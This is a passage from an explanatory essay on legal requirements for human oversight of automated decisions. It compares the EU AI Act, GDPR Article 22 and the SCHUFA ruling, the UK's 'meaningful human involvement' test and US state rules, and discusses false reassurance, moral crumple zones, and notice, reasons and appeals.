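Article 14(5) sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be between 4% and 20%. EU or national law can waive the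 second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, hiring and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay came partly because the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to judge for itself whether an override hidden two menus deep, for example, is good enough. In a November opinion column, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody explains exactly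 how companies should provide a competent overseer or who that person should be.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that Article 22 works as a general ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, put their own case and ask for a human to intervene.

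A company can't escape the ban by adding a person who approves everything. Under the European regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking these rules between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation (Xinhua, 2026, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*). Uber has appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). According to the regulator, no human reviewed these deactivations, so the case gives little guidance on software that makes recommendations to a person.

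The EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) helps answer this question. A bank refused a customer a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The customer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency gave only a general outline. It argued that the details were a trade secret and that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

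The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all consumer loan applicants with low scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not have obtained an explanation of the score, because the agency would not owe one and the bank would not know how the score worked. A loan officer's signature therefore does not by itself establish that a person made the decision.

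The ruling leaves two practical problems. SCHUFA's staff can correct a score but can't grant a loan, so a customer who wins a human review at the agency may still need to persuade the bank. The court also didn't define "strongly". A lender could test how much its officers rely on the score by hiding it in a random sample of files and seeing whether they decide differently. If their decisions hardly change, they aren't drawing strongly on the score. Frequent agreement with the score doesn't by itself prove deference, as with the police tool in Durham.

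The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, sets out questions about the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation to help clarify what a real human decision involves. Reviewers should be able to use information the software lacks. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist appointment. If the reviewer cannot take that into account, the decision may still count as solely automated.

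In another example, an insurer's agent tells claims assessors not to favour policyholders too often. Even if each assessor could read every file and had full authority to pay, the instruction would still undermine their review. The draft is better than Article 14 at identifying this kind of pressure, but it offers no threshold for how much is too much, and it isn't binding.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

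The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules, which took full effect on 5 February 2026, allow most such decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes these decisions must inform the person, let them make their case, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result.

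Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the Act itself sets a much weaker test. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence them. A decision can therefore fall outside that definition even if the analyst who could have changed it never opened the file.

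The ICO, the data protection regulator, looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers described the tools as decision support because a manager reviewed the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates properly. In its example, a manager reads the applications marked green, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated decisions.

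The same manager, using the same screen, therefore makes a human decision about one candidate and an automated one about the next. To answer the legal question, an employer has to know what happened to each candidate. It can't just describe its process in general or point to the experts who designed the scoring. The same reasoning would apply to software that sorts incoming hospital patients by urgency, an example from the ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026). A nurse who reassesses only the patients marked urgent would presumably leave the others with an automated decision.

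The regulator's final guidance on AI and automated decisions is late. The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September 2026, and *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming in November.

Under the UK test, the special safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty on public authorities can fill part of this gap. The duty comes from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A minister had ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep grammar schools, doubting that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' help, but had not found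 out whether it could.

Huq therefore argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. A duty to check the tool might have exposed the fault in Allegheny County, where the call workers corrected individual cases without realising that their tool was broken. But the duty to inquire binds only public authorities, and courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

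Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights goes further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, which calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough, and that reviewers need enough information and independence to reach their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The government had two months to answer the committee. That deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

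### State rules in the United States

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions, so the rules vary by state. California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
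- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the software has in effect replaced the human. The business must then tell people in advance that it uses the software, explain its role if they ask, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a person. Businesses that already use such software for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

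A manager with full authority who reads only the score fails the second part. However, the definition doesn't mention time. California's privacy law also exempts government bodies, most nonprofits and much of the data that federal health and bank privacy laws already cover, so the rule largely doesn't apply to judges, many hospitals or most bank lending.

California's separate rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, also cover software that "facilitates" a human decision, so adding a reviewer doesn't take an employer outside them. New York City's hiring law applies if a software score counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer might avoid the law by giving the score and the interview equal weight.

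The differences show up when the rules meet the manager who glances at a red application and rejects it:

| Rule | Did a person decide? | What this means for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | The rejection is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No, in the ICO's view | The rejection is allowed, but the candidate can ask for a human and contest it |
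| California privacy rules | No, because the manager ignored other relevant information | Advance notice, and an opt-out or appeal unless a hiring exception applies |
| California employment rules | It doesn't matter | The employer must not discriminate through the tool, and must keep records for four years |

### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Green's objection that oversight rules give false reassurance applies to all three kinds of policy Green surveyed: those that restrict fully automated decisions, those that leave the final decision to a human, and those that require oversight to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that any of them reliably protects people.

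Human review can do harm if it falsely reassures an agency into accepting a less accurate system. Suppose an agency with no reviewers would accept a system only if it were wrong in at most 4% of cases. It then adds reviewers who catch 20% of errors and never reject a correct output. Reassured, it buys a cheaper system that is wrong in 6% of cases. After review, 4.8% of decisions are wrong, more than the 4% it would have accepted without reviewers.

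More generally, if reviewers catch a share *h* of errors, oversight lets more errors through than it prevents once the system's error rate rises by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). That factor is 1.25 if they catch 20% and 2 if they catch half. So the objection is strongest where reviewers catch few errors but the organisation thinks they catch many. It is hard to know how much oversight loosens an agency's standards, because that requires knowing which systems the agency would have rejected without it.

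Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence before the agency could use the system. This would be slow, and a small council may not be able to run a proper trial. Letting agencies rely on tests done elsewhere could help, but the pretrial tool had opposite results in Dane County and Utah, which suggests that such evidence doesn't always transfer.

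In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that people can be blamed for failures they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had made mistakes, but the panel looked the same whether or not the valve had closed.

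The Uber crash in Tempe is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had reportedly been watching television and bore some of the blame, but no one else faced criminal charges.

Oversight rules could create more of these cases, since requiring an organisation to name an overseer also gives it someone to blame. The AI Act's fines fall on companies and other organisations, not on the doctor or loan officer who missed an error, but that person could still face risks such as an employer's disciplinary process or a negligence claim. McClune argues that workplaces already penalise people who override. If so, an overseer could get into trouble for stopping the system as well as for failing to stop it.

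There is still a good case for oversight rules, partly because they are easier to enforce than a rule that decisions must be correct. The Dutch authority could rely on the lack of human review to fine Uber, without having to prove that each driver was innocent of fraud. The rules also give operators grounds to object to their employer's demands. A loan officer with 65 files to check in a day can point out that the law requires enough support to check them properly.

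Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crick cites Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who list others, such as justifying a decision, being accountable for it, or slowing the process down. A judge who never improves on a risk score can still hear the defendant and explain the outcome. But an organisation that wants a person for these reasons shouldn't also count on that person to catch the system's mistakes.

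Green's objection seems strongest where a human's involvement removes other protections, as it does under the UK rules and California's privacy rules. Under those rules, a company owes the affected person less if it adds a weak reviewer and persuades the regulator that the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. The objection is weaker against the AI Act, which also requires risk management, record-keeping and an appropriate level of accuracy, regardless of how many people oversee the system. Lawmakers could keep requiring human involvement without letting it remove other protections.

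### Notice, reasons and appeal

Much of the research on oversight is about whether the operator exercises good judgement. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that it should also address whether the person subject to that judgement can understand and question it. This matters most when the operator's control is weak, because the affected person may be the only one able to notice a mistake.

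The affected person first has to know that software was involved. Levitina points out that a company can read Article 22 narrowly, decide that having a human reviewer exempts it, and tell people nothing. Someone who doesn't know about the software can't challenge that reading, and regulators will struggle to detect it. Levitina would have companies tell people in every case that software was involved and how much of the decision a human made. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the UK committee similarly wants organisations to state when they use AI for decisions with significant effects and what they use it for. A useful notice might read: "Software scored your application 612. A loan officer read your file, had the power to approve it, and refused it."

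People also need reasons specific enough to check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the EU's Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system actually used their data to reach the result. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the outcome may help. The AI Act adds a right to ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons for a refusal of credit whether a person or a computer made the decision, so a lender can't avoid this duty by adding a token reviewer.

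Giving affected people the reasons for a decision is valuable because they often know things the operator doesn't. For example, a borrower can see that a missed payment belongs to somebody with the same name. The loan officer may have no way to tell, in which case even an attentive officer would approve the error.

An appeal can then correct some of the mistakes the operator missed. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people at first, and its officers catch 10 of these mistakes. If 30 of the other 90 people appeal and the reviewers correct two thirds of those cases, another 20 get their loans. In this example, appeals fix twice as many mistakes as the officers do, but 70 people are still wrongly refused. Sixty of them never appealed, so making appeals easier would help more people than making the reviewers better.

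A reviewer who sees the same score and file as the first officer may well defer to the score too. It would be better to send the appeal to a different person, give them the borrower's new evidence, and hide the score until they have decided the appeal.

Appeals also take time, and the person appealing usually bears the harm in the meantime. The Uber investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, and the fine came four years after the period it covered had ended. A driver locked out of the app loses income every day, so a thorough review three weeks later is a poor substitute for a short one beforehand. If passengers' safety isn't at stake, the company could leave the account open until somebody has looked at the case.
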